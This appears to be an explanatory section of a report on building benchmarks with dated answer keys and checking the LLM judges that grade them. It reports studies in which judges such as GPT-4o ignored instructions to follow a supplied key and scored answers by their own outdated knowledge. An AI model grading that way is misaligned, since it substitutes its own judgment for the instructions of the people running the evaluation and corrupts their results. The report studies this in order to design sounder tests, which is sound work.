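Outdated passages also affect a model's answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and including it made Qwen2.5 7B's answers match the old answer key more often and current facts less often. A test that gives models documents should therefore date the documents as well as the answers.

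For renamed entities, a key also needs dated aliases. Suppose a question asks which laboratory Ruth Adeyemi directed in April 2024. A key with only "Northgate Institute" would mark "Halden Centre" wrong. An undated list of both names would fix that, but it would also give full marks to the old name when the question is what the institute is called now. With the dates from a dated name record, the grader can distinguish three cases:

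- The name was valid on the date in the question. The answer is right.
- The name belongs to the same entity but was not valid on that date. The answer identifies the right entity under the wrong name.
- The name belongs to another entity. "Halden Orme" is wrong for April 2024, because it did not exist yet.

Researchers should rebuild the answer key from its sources before each round of testing and keep the old versions. They can then rescore earlier answers to see whether a change in a model's score came from the model or the key.

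### When the grader's knowledge is out of date

Many benchmarks use a language model as a *judge* to compare each answer with the key. These judges are often reliable for ordinary facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), judges based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. But two judges with old training data could agree and both be wrong about a recent rename.

The most direct evidence on this comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced correct answers in the answer key with false ones and tested whether 13 judges would follow the new key, as instructed. The judges often rejected answers that matched it. When the replacement was a plausible alternative, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8.4 to 22.0 percentage points, depending on the question set. With random replacements of the same type, it fell by up to 48.7 points. GPT-5's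 accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points.

A judge that never learned of a rename is in much the same position, because the key contradicts what it learned. "Halden Centre" would be a plausible replacement for "Northgate Institute", so the smaller losses are probably the better guide. Lee and colleagues also found that judges followed the key more readily on fast-changing facts than on stable ones. This is reassuring for questions about recent office-holders, but less so for names, which usually last for years. Instructing GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key reduced its losses but did not eliminate them. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible replacements but often increased the losses on random ones.

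*Task Matters* (2025) found a similar bias in a check of 50 examples. Agreement between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In the disagreements the researchers examined, GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge. They suspect that stronger models may be worse judges for this reason, but GPT-5's results in the larger study suggest the opposite.

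Judging whether two names refer to one entity is also difficult. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) asked three models to score decisions about whether two database entries describe the same thing. In their main test, reversing the decision while keeping the evidence the same changed the score by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53% to 99% of pairs. The researchers acknowledge that a good judge should change its score when a right decision becomes a wrong one, so this result does not prove bias. They also treat higher scores for "no match" decisions as a sign of bias, but they drew most of those pairs at random, so nearly all of the decisions were right and deserved high scores.

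Two other results are more worrying for renames. In six of nine conditions on medical terms, hiding the names lowered the scores of 61% to 69% of true matches by more than 2 points, so the judges relied heavily on names. A shared name could also mislead them. In one example, a model that had to match entries itself gave a score of 8 out of 10 for matching the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* with the whole film series. But Claude Opus 4.7's scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (0.87 on the same scale) in a check that included harder pairs. The study does not cover recent facts, so it can't show how judges handle names from after their cutoffs.

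It is safer to have the judge only extract the name, the date and any hedge from the response, and have an ordinary program compare the name and date with the dated name record. People should still check a sample, because extraction can fail too. AbstentionBench's judge, which labels responses as abstentions or not, matched human labels 82.3% of the time. At that rate, about 35 of the 200 hedging labels in the earlier example would be wrong.

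Researchers can also test the judge before using it by submitting the answer key's own entries as model answers. If the judge marks "Halden Centre" wrong when that is the answer in the key, the judge is wrong, and a person should grade that item.
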